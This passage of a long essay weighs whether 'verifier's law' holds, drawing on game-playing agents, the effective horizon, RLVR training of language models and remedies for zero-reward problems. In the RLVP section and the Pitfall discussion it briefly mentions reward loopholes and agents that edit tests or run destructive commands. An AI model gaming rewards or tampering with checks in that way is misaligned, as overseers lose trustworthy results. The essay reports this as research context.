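| Glyphbox | GPT-5.2 | 12.56%, best of 37 games |
| BALROG's agent, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.61%, best of five games |
| PRO-LONG, first game only | GPT-5.6 | 25.66%, best of ten games |
| PRO-LONG, five games from one seed | GPT-5.6 | 40.8%, best game in ten series |

Most of these figures are the best of several games, and the number of games varies, so small differences between them mean little. For instance, PRO-LONG's 25.66% was the best of ten first games, while GPT-6 Astra had only five tries. An average would better reflect a typical game.

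The 40.8% also comes from an easier version of the task, in which the agent returns to the same dungeon and can look up where the stairs were and what killed it last time. This makes *NetHack* more like the Atari games, which have fixed rooms. Some of what the agent learned, such as when to run from a monster, might help in any dungeon. But the experiment can't separate these general lessons from knowledge of one map, because every series stayed on one seed.

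### What agents that know the rules still get wrong

Models did not always act on the rules they knew. In a separate conversation, BALROG's researchers asked the models about common beginners' mistakes. GPT-4o correctly described rotten food as dangerous, yet it often died from eating it. Models also left the dungeon by the stairs on the first level, although they could explain that this ends the game. BALROG calls this a "knowing-doing gap". Fox and colleagues warned their agents against both mistakes in the instructions, so the agents had some help with the problem from the start.

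Finding a first reward is not the main difficulty for these agents either, at least when the reward is the in-game score. In CodeHack, reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 22 points to 203, even with single commands.

Searching a map is a different skill, and the models of 2024 were bad at it. In another of BALROG's games, the player must find a coin in a house with 40 rooms. Many models revisited rooms, and GPT-4o found the coin only once in 20 attempts. Ordinary code can largely fix this by tracking where the agent has been. With CodeHack's skills, GPT-5 succeeded almost every time on three small *NetHack*-based tasks that mainly test navigation.

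The 2024 models' spatial reasoning also failed in fights. A player can stand in a narrow corridor to avoid being surrounded by monsters, but the models often ended up cornered. They were even worse at planning, and none solved BALROG's boulder puzzles, which require pushing four boulders onto four targets and can become impossible after one careless push. Skills helped only partly with planning. They raised GPT-5's success rate from 28% to 97% on a task that required finding a wand and using it in combat, but only from zero to 25% on the hardest quest, which combined exploration, fighting and the use of several items.

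Memory matters too, since BALROG's standard agent sees only its last 16 observations in a game that lasts thousands of steps. But PRO-LONG's complete log helped only a little within a single game, so forgetting can't be the whole problem. Cupiał and colleagues say their agents still lack fine tactical control, rare knowledge of the game and the ability to manage supplies over the long term, among other things, and that their results "do not come close to solving NetHack".

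The length of the games supports the same conclusion. Fox and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 actions per game, but a series of five games took around 24,000 in total, or roughly 5,000 each. Most of the characters probably died long before the limit. AutoAscend, which descends more slowly, typically lasts more than five times as long.

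## 2025: Whether the games contradict the claim

By 2026, learning agents had beaten the average human in both Atari games and mined diamonds in *Minecraft*, but none had won *NetHack*. Whether this record contradicts verifier's law depends on how one reads the law, because Wei's and Karpathy's posts support at least three different claims:

- Eventual success: AI will sooner or later solve every task that is solvable and easy to check.
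- Order: AI solves easily checked tasks before tasks that are hard to check.
- Ease: the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI on it.

Wei states the claims about eventual success and ease outright. The claim about order is closer to Karpathy's post.

### How the games score

The table rates each game on Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three requirements. Neither Wei nor Karpathy rates these games in his post, so the ratings are a matter of judgement.

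| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* | *NetHack* | *Minecraft* diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a win | Yes |
| Speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low noise | Mostly, apart from a few loopholes | Yes | A win, yes; the score, no | Yes |
| Continuous reward | Only among attempts that reach the first key | Yes, but standing still beats most exploration | The score, yes; a win, no | With item rewards, yes; the diamond alone, no |
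| Resettable | Yes, to any saved point | Yes, to any saved point | Yes, but usually in a new dungeon | Yes, but usually in a new world |
| Efficient | Yes | Yes | Fast steps, very long games | Slow |
| Rewardable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claim it weakens | Ease | Ease | Ease and order | Ease, slightly |

The *Minecraft* diamond task is the weakest evidence against the law. The game runs slowly, and a reward for the diamond alone gives every failed attempt the same score, so we would expect some difficulty even if the law is true.

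None of the games refutes the claim about eventual success, because that claim has no deadline. Wei's prediction for the next few years covers only problems with all five properties. The task of winning *NetHack* lacks continuous reward, so the prediction doesn't apply to it.

*NetHack* counts against a strict claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, because AI has become good at many tasks that are harder to check than a win in the game. In an essay that appears alongside *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* on his blog, Wei says that language models got good at summarising and translating faster than researchers could develop good tests for those skills. A defender could reply that models learned these skills mainly by imitating text and that the law is about reinforcement learning, which would save the claim by narrowing it.

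### Equal checks and unequal results

The best evidence against the claim that checkable tasks are easier for AI to master comes from two Atari games. *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge* are equally checkable, yet DQN far outscored people at *Breakout* and scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found the same kind of variation on a larger scale. They collected 155 short game environments, including 67 from Atari, and a program supplied the reward in every one. Within five million steps, PPO found the best possible policy in 95 environments and DQN found it in 117. Neither algorithm found it in 36 of the environments.

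To explain the difference, Laidlaw and his co-authors devised a measure called the effective horizon. It comes from a very simple learning algorithm:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random to the end of the game. Do this m times and average the total reward.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence, then repeat from the new position.

If the game offers A actions, the effective horizon is

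H = k + log_A(m),

for the cheapest k and m that find the best policy at least half the time. In a game of T choices, the algorithm needs T² × A^H steps. H is small when random play after a good move earns clearly more than random play after a bad one.

The researchers calculate that H is at most 8.2 for an opening stretch of *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the controls slowed so that 15 choices are enough to earn a reward. The limits are 2.9 and 1 for ten choices of *Frostbite* and *H.E.R.O.*, two other Atari games. All three games have 18 actions, so the limits correspond to about 4.4 trillion steps for *Montezuma's Revenge*, 440,000 for *Frostbite* and 1,800 for *H.E.R.O.* *Centipede* has a higher limit on H than *Montezuma's Revenge*, at 10.

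Across the environments that PPO solved, estimates based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps it needed. With the best cut-off, their predictions of whether PPO would succeed at all were right in 86% of cases, compared with 61% for always guessing "yes". Checkability hardly varies among these environments, so it can't explain which ones PPO failed to solve.

These environments are fully predictable, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) repeats the comparison with sticky actions. PPO was again much more likely to succeed where a few steps of lookahead were enough. A bigger weakness is that the measure doesn't account for skills that carry over from one moment to another. It predicts about 5 billion steps for a short version of *Pong*, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000, probably because a network that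 has learned to hit the ball once can do it again.

### Reachability as a second condition

The comparison suggests that the law needs a second condition, reachability, which is the learner's chance of succeeding at least once in the attempts it is allowed. Under the amended law, checkable tasks would be easy to train AI on if the learner can also reach successes to learn from. This version is inferred from the evidence, but several writers come close to stating it.

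*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) separates the two conditions. When a program checks a language model's answers, the reward is often less noisy than human preferences, but successes may be rare. The main difficulty then shifts from judging quality to exploring. Wei also recognises the problem in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, where he writes that imitation is useful at first to "bootstrap to nonzero pass rate", but he doesn't include a nonzero pass rate among his five properties.

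Whether an agent can reach a reward depends on the agent as well as the task. In October 2025, a month before his post on verifiability, Karpathy told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* about an early OpenAI project to train an agent to operate web pages with a mouse and keyboard. He said the project came far too early, because an agent that clicks at random finds rewards too rarely to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, and Karpathy thinks a network must first acquire good representations from pretraining.

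His account is a recollection, but OpenAI's comparison of pretrained and random weights in *Minecraft* is close to a controlled test. The task was equally checkable for both networks, yet only the pretrained one made much progress.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a mathematical version of this dependence for language models. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to question x, and π\*(y | x) the probability after ideal training. Their coverage coefficient is the largest value of

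π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

The coefficient is roughly the number of answers one must draw from the starting model to get a good one by chance. If an ideally trained model would give a particular answer half the time and the starting model gives it once in a million tries, the coefficient is at least 500,000.

Foster and his co-authors prove that better exploration can greatly reduce how many answers need checking, but not how many the model has to generate. The number of samples grows at least in proportion to the coefficient, up to a limit set by how far training may move the model. So even if checking took no time or compute, training would still take a lot of compute for a model that almost never produces a good answer. The proof covers a simplified kind of model, so it suggests but doesn't guarantee the same result in real training.

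*Rethinking Verifiability* describes a hypothetical learner that has already explored every possible solution to its training problems and knows how the checker scores each one. Only a learner with such unlimited resources could ignore reachability, because a real learner's budget limits how many solutions it can try.

### Replies in defence of the law

Wei's fifth property, continuous reward, may already account for these games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learner's attempts can't be ranked before the first key, so a defender could say that the game isn't very verifiable in Wei's sense. *T1* (2026), on training AI agents to do long command-line tasks, shows how much this property can matter. Under a pass-or-fail reward, complete successes were too rare for the agent to learn from. The researchers instead rewarded the agent for how many of each task's many built-in checks it passed, and failed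 attempts began to earn different scores.

This is the best of the replies, but it leaves much unexplained. By Wei's own account, most benchmarks lack continuous reward and AI has solved most of them anyway, so a lack of continuous reward can't be enough to make a task hard. *Pitfall*'s score does rank a beginner's attempts, but standing still ranks near the top.

It is also unclear whose attempts the reward has to rank. The score in *Montezuma's Revenge* ranks human games well, from a few hundred points to over a million, but it fails to rank a random player's games because nearly all of them score zero. If the fifth property requires this particular learner's attempts to earn different scores, then it too depends on the learner and is nearly the same as reachability.

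Laidlaw and colleagues' work partly supports Wei here. In one of their examples, every correct action earns a point, but the game withholds all the points until the end. The effective horizon is about as short as it would be if the game awarded each point immediately. A late reward is therefore not necessarily a problem if slightly better play earns a slightly higher total. But if only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, the effective horizon is about as long as the game.

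A defender might instead point out that Wei promises success only on tasks that are "possible to solve". These games meet that condition, since people have beaten them many times. A program can win too, at least in the version of *NetHack* that the hand-written bot BotHack beat in 2015. But a hand-written bot's win doesn't show that training can find the solution, and the law is about how easy it is to train AI.

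The phrase is also vague. A computer can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, and with unlimited time it could always find them, but nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. If "possible" means possible in principle, Wei's law implies that AI will factor any such number. If it means possible for AI to learn in practice, the claim that AI will eventually succeed is true almost by definition.

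Agents eventually solved most of these games, which supports the claim about eventual success. The results are weaker evidence that the games were easy for AI, because Agent57 needed billions of frames, and other agents needed saved states, human recordings or a list of intermediate items, none of which the final score provides.

A delay of a few years, such as the five between DQN's score of zero and Agent57, also does not disprove a general tendency. Researchers singled out these four games because existing methods failed at them, so the games are weak evidence of how often checkable tasks are hard. Laidlaw and colleagues' collection is less selective, and at least one of two standard algorithms solved 119 of its 155 environments, or 77%. But those environments were only 10 to 200 choices long, and a proper test would also need tasks that are hard to check.

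In a version of his post that uses the name "verifier's rule", Wei says the rule is not about how long AI would need to solve a problem. He is comparing it with P = NP, the open question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, so he probably means computing time rather than years. Either way, saying that some tasks are easier to train on must mean that they take less practice, computation or human effort. By any of those measures, *Montezuma's Revenge* was much harder than *Breakout*.

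Checkable tasks therefore tend to be easier for AI to master, but the exceptions are large enough that ease is not proportional to checkability alone.

### Whether the amended law is circular

Adding reachability could make the law circular. If the only evidence that a task is reachable is that some AI has learned it, then "AI learns checkable tasks that it can reach" explains nothing. The condition is useful only if researchers can estimate reachability before training succeeds.

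Letting the untrained learner try gives a good estimate of its success rate when successes are common, but not when they are rare. If all of 10,000 attempts fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so a budget of a million attempts could yield 300 successes or none.

Methods for estimating rare events can go further. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers outputs that a model produces between once in 100,000 tries and once in a billion. Its method splits the event into levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. A one-in-a-billion success could consist of nine steps that each succeed one time in ten, and a few hundred tries would be enough to estimate the chance of each step. In a game, each step could start from a saved state. But someone has to know what counts as getting closer to success, and levels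 based on a score like *Pitfall*'s would be the wrong ones.

Another option is importance sampling, which deliberately makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to find inputs that trigger a rare output.

The 40-step corridor shows how the idea would apply to a game. A player that goes forward 90% of the time gets through in about 1.5% of attempts. A random player is (0.5/0.9)^40 times as likely to take the same route, which is about 6 in 100 billion. Multiplying the two gives the random player's success rate, about one in a trillion, without having to wait for the random player to succeed.

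This works only if someone already has a better player. A human recording or a hand-written bot can show how far a game is beyond a beginner's reach, but a problem that nobody has solved may have no such player. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that in language models, too, importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and then wrongly estimates their probability as zero.

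The effective horizon is the measure least open to the charge of circularity, because researchers calculate it from the game and the starting policy, not from the results of training. It also changes when they add intermediate rewards or start from a pretrained policy. In small grid worlds with added rewards, the predicted change in training time correlated with the actual change at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, so the predictions were useful but rough.

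The calculation is limited because it needs a complete table of the game's states. Laidlaw and colleagues dropped any game with more than 100 million states. *Montezuma's Revenge* exceeded that limit even when shortened to 20 slowed-down choices, and a full game of *NetHack* far exceeds it. Anyone who had the table could also use it to compute the best policy directly.

Reachability is therefore not circular in principle, but it is hardest to estimate for the tasks where a forecast would be most valuable. Researchers can still test whether reachability matters by changing the learner's chance of a first success while keeping the check the same. Salimans and Chen did this through their choice of starting points, and OpenAI did it with pretraining.

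## 2024–2026: Pretrained knowledge and exploration in language models

Since 2024, AI developers have trained language models on automatically scored mathematics and programming problems. As with game-playing agents, this training stalls when no attempt succeeds. But a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it can usually solve some of the problems before this training begins.

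### Learning from a group of checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the main technique behind reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes RLVR as using a program that gives the model a reward of 1 if its final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. In mathematics, the program compares the answer with a known solution, and in programming, it runs the model's code on a set of tests.

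Training starts from a base model, which has been through pretraining but no reinforcement learning, or from a model that has also learned from worked solutions. A widely used algorithm, GRPO, then repeats four steps for each problem:

1. The model writes a group of answers, for example 16.
2. The program marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm compares each mark with the group's average.
4. Training makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

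The size of the push on answer i is its advantage,

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where r_i is the answer's mark, r̄ is the group's average, σ is the standard deviation of the marks and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If eight of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1 and each wrong one about −1. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the 15 wrong answers gets −0.26. A rare success therefore has a large effect on the model when it happens.

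### Groups in which every answer fails

If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward then contributes nothing to the gradient for that problem, just as it contributed nothing for game-playing agents whose attempts all scored zero. A penalty for drifting from the starting model may still change the parameters, but it contains no information about how to solve the problem. *LatentRevise* (2026) calls such problems "zero-hit".

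A group in which every answer is right also teaches the model nothing, as *RLVP* (2026) points out. The model learns only from mixed groups. If it solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of N answers is mixed is

1 − (1 − p)^N − p^N.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed | Average number of groups until a mixed one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 1 |
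| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |
| One in a million | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

Suppose each problem comes up ten times in training. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time then has about an 80% chance of producing at least one mixed group. If the model solves it only 0.01% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, so the model will probably learn nothing from that problem directly, although practice on other problems may help.

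### What the base model already solves

Most of the mathematics and programming problems that developers use rank high in this table. Cai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. It solved 17.7% of them with one attempt each and 94.1% with up to 256 attempts. On the harder 2024 AIME, an American school competition, it solved 1.1% with one attempt and 40% with up to 256. The model could therefore already produce plenty of correct answers to learn from before reinforcement learning began.

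A model that chose words at random would almost never reach a right answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), it would write one particular 20-token answer about once in 10^94 attempts. Many different texts may reach the right answer, but far too few for random search to be practical. Pretraining therefore helped models find right answers in mathematics and code, roughly as watching human players helped OpenAI's *Minecraft* agent find rewards.

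Jiang (2025), in *The Era of Exploration*, calls the cost of pretraining an "exploration tax" that developers pay in advance. He uses this idea to explain why small models reason much better after distillation, which means training them on solutions written by a larger model. He argues that small models are large enough to reason well but rarely find good solutions by themselves, and that distillation lets them benefit from the larger model's pretraining. He thinks the alternative explanation, that reinforcement learning works badly in small models, is unlikely because most of the method's successes before language models involved very small networks.

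The rapid progress in mathematics and code is good evidence that checkable tasks are easy to train on once the model sometimes succeeds at them. It is much weaker evidence about checkable tasks on which the base model almost always fails.

### Whether training finds new solutions

In April 2025, Yue and colleagues questioned whether RLVR teaches models to solve anything new. They used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@k at large k stays about the same or falls.

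Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 1%. Its pass@1 is 10.5%, and its pass@256 is about 96%, because it usually solves even the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers it on the hard one to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

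Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, by contrast, did let models solve problems they could not solve before.

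With so many attempts, a base model might sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. One set of school-level problems included 25 that the base model solved, but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one answer contained correct reasoning, so lucky guesses evidently don't explain the result.

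One likely cause is that training makes the correct answers a model already gives often more likely, and its rare correct answers less likely. *F-GRPO* (2026) is an attempt to prevent this forgetting.

Most of the models in the comparison were trained on fairly small public datasets. One coding model, for instance, was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. Yue and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that continued scaling or better exploration might do more.

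ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known result on the other side. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao et al., 2025) reports that ProRL extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model did badly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. The paper adds that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of training problems, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new skill.

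### From zero to every problem

Sun and colleagues designed a cleaner test based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model couldn't have read the solutions online. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

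Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 tries each. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere. The researchers then trained it in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed, so a program that passed seven tests out of ten earned 0.7. This score rose quickly and then levelled off. The model still wrote a fully correct program less than once in 10,000 attempts.
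2. They switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 for anything else. For another 450 steps or so, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the final model solved every test puzzle.

Each training step covered 48 puzzles with 16 answers each, or 768 answers. At one success in 10,000, 450 steps would produce only about 35 correct programs. Even this small number is very different from zero, because each success can make the next one more likely.

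The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond what it could do in any practical number of tries, but it can't show that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. If the model failed 12,800 times in a row, its average success rate was probably below about 2 in 10,000, but it could have been one in a million. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually include a correct solution. Claims that a model learned something "new" therefore have to specify how many attempts the old model was allowed, as do claims about reachability.

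The two-stage method didn't work on a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles. The share of passed tests rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on separate skills, such as simulating a rotating box or a moving one, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a ball that repeats the same path forever.

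### Results from 2026

Cai and colleagues repeated the pass@k comparison in June 2026 with five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. Their own method, which adds a few worked solutions from a teacher model, raised it by 9.8 points. The trained model solved the problem in 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed in 256 tries.

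Some of that movement could be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may solve the problem in one test and fail it in another without any change in ability. The trained models solved 226 cases that the base models had failed and failed 38 that the base models had solved, which reduced the number of unsolved cases from 538 to 350. A difference that large between gains and losses is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

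The base models' scores also look surprisingly low. One model, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first try and only 16.7% within 256 tries. The test conditions, such as a limit on answer length, may have held the models back. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to cope with those conditions.

The −0.5 average covers a wide range of results. Ordinary RLVR lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but it improved Qwen3-8B on all three sets. On the 2025 AIME, Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly higher than with the teacher's help. So ordinary training sometimes extends what a model can solve, but not reliably.

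These experiments partly support both sides. When the reward is pass-or-fail and the problems are mixed, RLVR mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. The clearest gains on problems that models couldn't solve before came when researchers added help, such as partial credit or a teacher's solutions.

### Coverage in theory

The theory by Foster and colleagues helps explain why the base model matters so much. Coverage is good if the base model already gives, at least occasionally, the answers that ideal training would favour, and poor if it almost never does.

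In their formula, the number of answers a learner has to generate is at least on the order of

min(C, e^(R/β)).

Here C is the coverage coefficient, R is the largest possible reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from the base model. The second term is the largest factor by which training can raise an answer's probability under this penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Halving β raises it to about 485 million. A strong penalty therefore reduces the computation training needs, but only by ruling out large changes.

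XPO, an earlier method, adds a bonus for unfamiliar answers to the training objective. In this simplified setting, the number of answers it needs to check doesn't depend on coverage, but nobody knows how to do its calculations quickly. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only by adjusting the model during training can keep both the number of checks and the running time manageable.

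The paper's method, SpannerSampling, avoids this problem by drawing extra answers from the base model and using them to narrow down which answers are worth checking. It needs few checks, and its running time is reasonable as long as the base model has good coverage. If the base model almost never gives a good answer, SpannerSampling is slow too.

A learner that can return to a partial answer and continue from there may need much less coverage. Under some further assumptions, it needs to cover each next token well rather than the whole answer. In the 40-step corridor, a random player has a coverage coefficient of about a trillion for the complete route, but only 2 for each step. Go-Explore gained a similar advantage by loading saved states.

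These proofs assume one fixed reward and a model in which only the last layer can change. Sun and colleagues' two-stage method doesn't contradict them, because its first stage uses a different reward to move the model to a better starting point.

### Easier problems

Mixing in easier problems is the simplest remedy when every answer fails. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested it on a puzzle in which ten branches of ten points each lead out from a centre. The model receives a list of the connections and the end point of one branch, and must write the path from the centre to that point. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded.

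They first tried four existing algorithms, including three designed to give better feedback or encourage more varied answers. All four scored zero. On a smaller puzzle with three branches of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four worked. The algorithms could therefore learn this kind of puzzle, but only when the model could already solve it some of the time.

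The researchers then made half of the training problems easier, with five branches of five points. Trained with an ordinary algorithm and rewarded only for correct paths, the model reached about 85% on the hard puzzles. A model trained only on the easier puzzles reached about 65% on the hard ones. The easier puzzles had evidently taught it a search method that also worked on bigger ones.

Other easy puzzles didn't help. When the easy puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to look at two branches and then stop. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. In both cases it solved the easy puzzles and failed the hard ones.

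Sun and colleagues found the same thing in *Manufactoria*. They tried two sequences of easier puzzles of about equal difficulty. One taught the model to recognise patterns in the tape, and the model then learned nearly all of the target family. The other taught it to read the tape as a number, and the model's success rate on the target puzzles stayed low. A useful curriculum has to teach the skill the hard problem requires, and someone has to know or discover which skill that is.

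### Partial solutions and hints

A model can start partway through a known solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. Starting from the beginning, it succeeds about once in 9,500 attempts, and only 0.17% of groups of 16 attempts are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. If it is given the first seven steps, it succeeds 6.4% of the time, and 65% of groups are mixed. Training can then remove the given steps one at a time, as Salimans and Chen did with a recorded game of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Cai and colleagues cite two such methods for language models, one that starts from later parts of a solution and one that reveals as much of the solution as the model needs.

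Cai and colleagues' own method uses only a few complete solutions. The model first attempts every problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by when the first correct answer appears. They pick ten problems that took more than 32 attempts and ten that the model never solved, train the model to imitate a teacher's solutions to those 20, and then run ordinary GRPO on a suitable range of problems. They do all of this three times. The repeated attempts are also a practical way to estimate reachability before training, though only down to about one success in a few hundred.

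The comparison with ordinary RLVR changed both the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, so the 9.8-point gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

PICO, a method from *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026), intervenes only when every answer in a group fails. It uses an expert's guidance to produce a solution, checks it and substitutes it for one of the failed answers. In a group of 16, that correct answer would have an advantage of about 3.9. An expert's solution may be excellent but hard for the model to learn from because it is unlike anything the model would write, so PICO keeps the solution close to the model's own way of writing.

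Developers could instead train the model on many expert solutions. Cai and colleagues object that this makes the result depend heavily on the teacher and can cause the model to forget other skills. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei recommends moving on from imitation once a model can make reasonable attempts, because its strengths differ from a human's.

### Rewards for partial progress

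Partial marks can separate one failed answer from another, as they did in *Manufactoria*. *RLVP* applies the same idea to an agent's actions while it fixes a bug. If four attempts all fail the final test, the agent can still receive bonuses for running tests or making measurable progress, and penalties for using destructive commands or editing the tests. The four total scores then differ, which gives the agent a signal to learn from.

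Rewards of this kind can mislead a learner, as the score in *Pitfall* did. If an agent never completes a fix but often loses points for destructive commands, its best policy may become doing almost nothing. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by giving partial credit only at the start, then rewarding only complete solutions.

Some rewards that look dense are also zero when every attempt fails. Two of the methods that failed in Prakash and Buvanesh's test score each step by how much it improves the chance of eventual success. They estimate that chance before and after the step by having the model complete the answer several times from each point. If every completion fails, both estimates are zero and the step earns nothing.

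More frequent rewards help only if pursuing them leads towards a solution. Prakash and Buvanesh tried to fix one of these methods by using a better model to complete the answers. Between 50% and 60% of steps then earned a non-zero score, but the model being trained still never solved the puzzle and often ended up repeating the same words.

Another approach gives the model fewer choices. In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue for an extra training stage that picks out a small set of useful actions before reinforcement learning starts. CodeHack's hand-written *NetHack* skills made success easier to reach for a similar reason.

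### Exploration bonuses

Novelty bonuses were the first big advance on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but there is less evidence that similar ideas help language models with problems they never solve. One method Prakash and Buvanesh tested rewards a model for getting at least one answer right in a group, which should encourage it to vary its answers. The model scored zero on the hard puzzle with this method. The method also pushes very strongly against failed answers when nearly every answer fails, and the model began to output repeated characters. A stronger drift penalty prevented this but didn't produce any correct answers.

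That result comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle. Still, Jiang thinks the next large gains will come from exploration, but concedes that it has had few successes in language models so far. Developers mostly just sample from the model, sometimes with settings that make its answers more varied.

| Remedy | What it adds to the pass-or-fail reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial marks, then pass-or-fail (Sun and colleagues) | The share of tests passed | No puzzle solved in 128 tries | Every test puzzle solved |
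| Easier puzzles (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Similar problems of half the size | 0% | About 85% |
| Badly matched easier puzzles (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Problems that allow a shortcut | 0% | Hard puzzles still unsolved |
| Teacher's solutions and a curriculum (Cai and colleagues) | 20 worked solutions a round | Base model's pass@256 | 9.8 points higher on average |
| Scores for individual steps (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Estimated progress towards success | 0% | 0% |
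| Reward for varied answers (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Credit for one success per group | 0% | 0% |

### Priors or exploration

Two essays from 2025 draw different lessons from the success of pretraining. In *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, a colleague of Wei's, divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent knows before it starts. He argues that researchers spent decades on algorithms and that almost none of them paid attention to priors. Like Karpathy, he points to OpenAI's early attempts at web agents, which lacked the knowledge that language models later supplied. Yao now thinks researchers should reverse the old order of priorities and put the algorithm last.

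He also thinks that pretraining is useful for acting only because models can reason before they act. In the usual theory, reasoning should make learning harder, since it adds infinitely many possible thoughts to the actions an agent can choose from. Yao compares it to hiding a prize in one of two boxes and then adding infinitely many empty ones. His explanation, which he admits is incomplete, is that a pretrained model has been trained on similar boxes and can use them to find the prize.

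Prakash and Buvanesh's results fit Yao's low ranking of the algorithm fairly well, since changing the algorithm didn't help on the hard puzzle, while changing the training problems made the puzzle solvable. But the results also show that priors alone aren't enough, because the same pretrained model ended at 0% or about 85% depending on which problems it practised.

Jiang accepts that pretraining has done most of the exploration so far, and concludes that progress now depends on getting beyond it. He separates two ways of using computing power for exploration: choosing which problems a model practises on, and choosing which attempts it makes at each one. Most work on the four games concerned the choice of attempts, because the game was fixed. In language models, the measured gains from easier problems and curricula come from the choice of problems. Jiang considers the choice of problems less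 well understood, because nobody has a clear rule for which problems will help with which others.

Yao also thinks the value of pretraining depends on how close a task is to the text a model has read. He says language models start with much weaker priors for video games than for conversation. He first noticed the problem in 2019, when he built an agent for text adventure games on top of GPT-2. The agent needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't carry over to the next one.

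## 2025–2026: Language-model agents in games with unfamiliar rules

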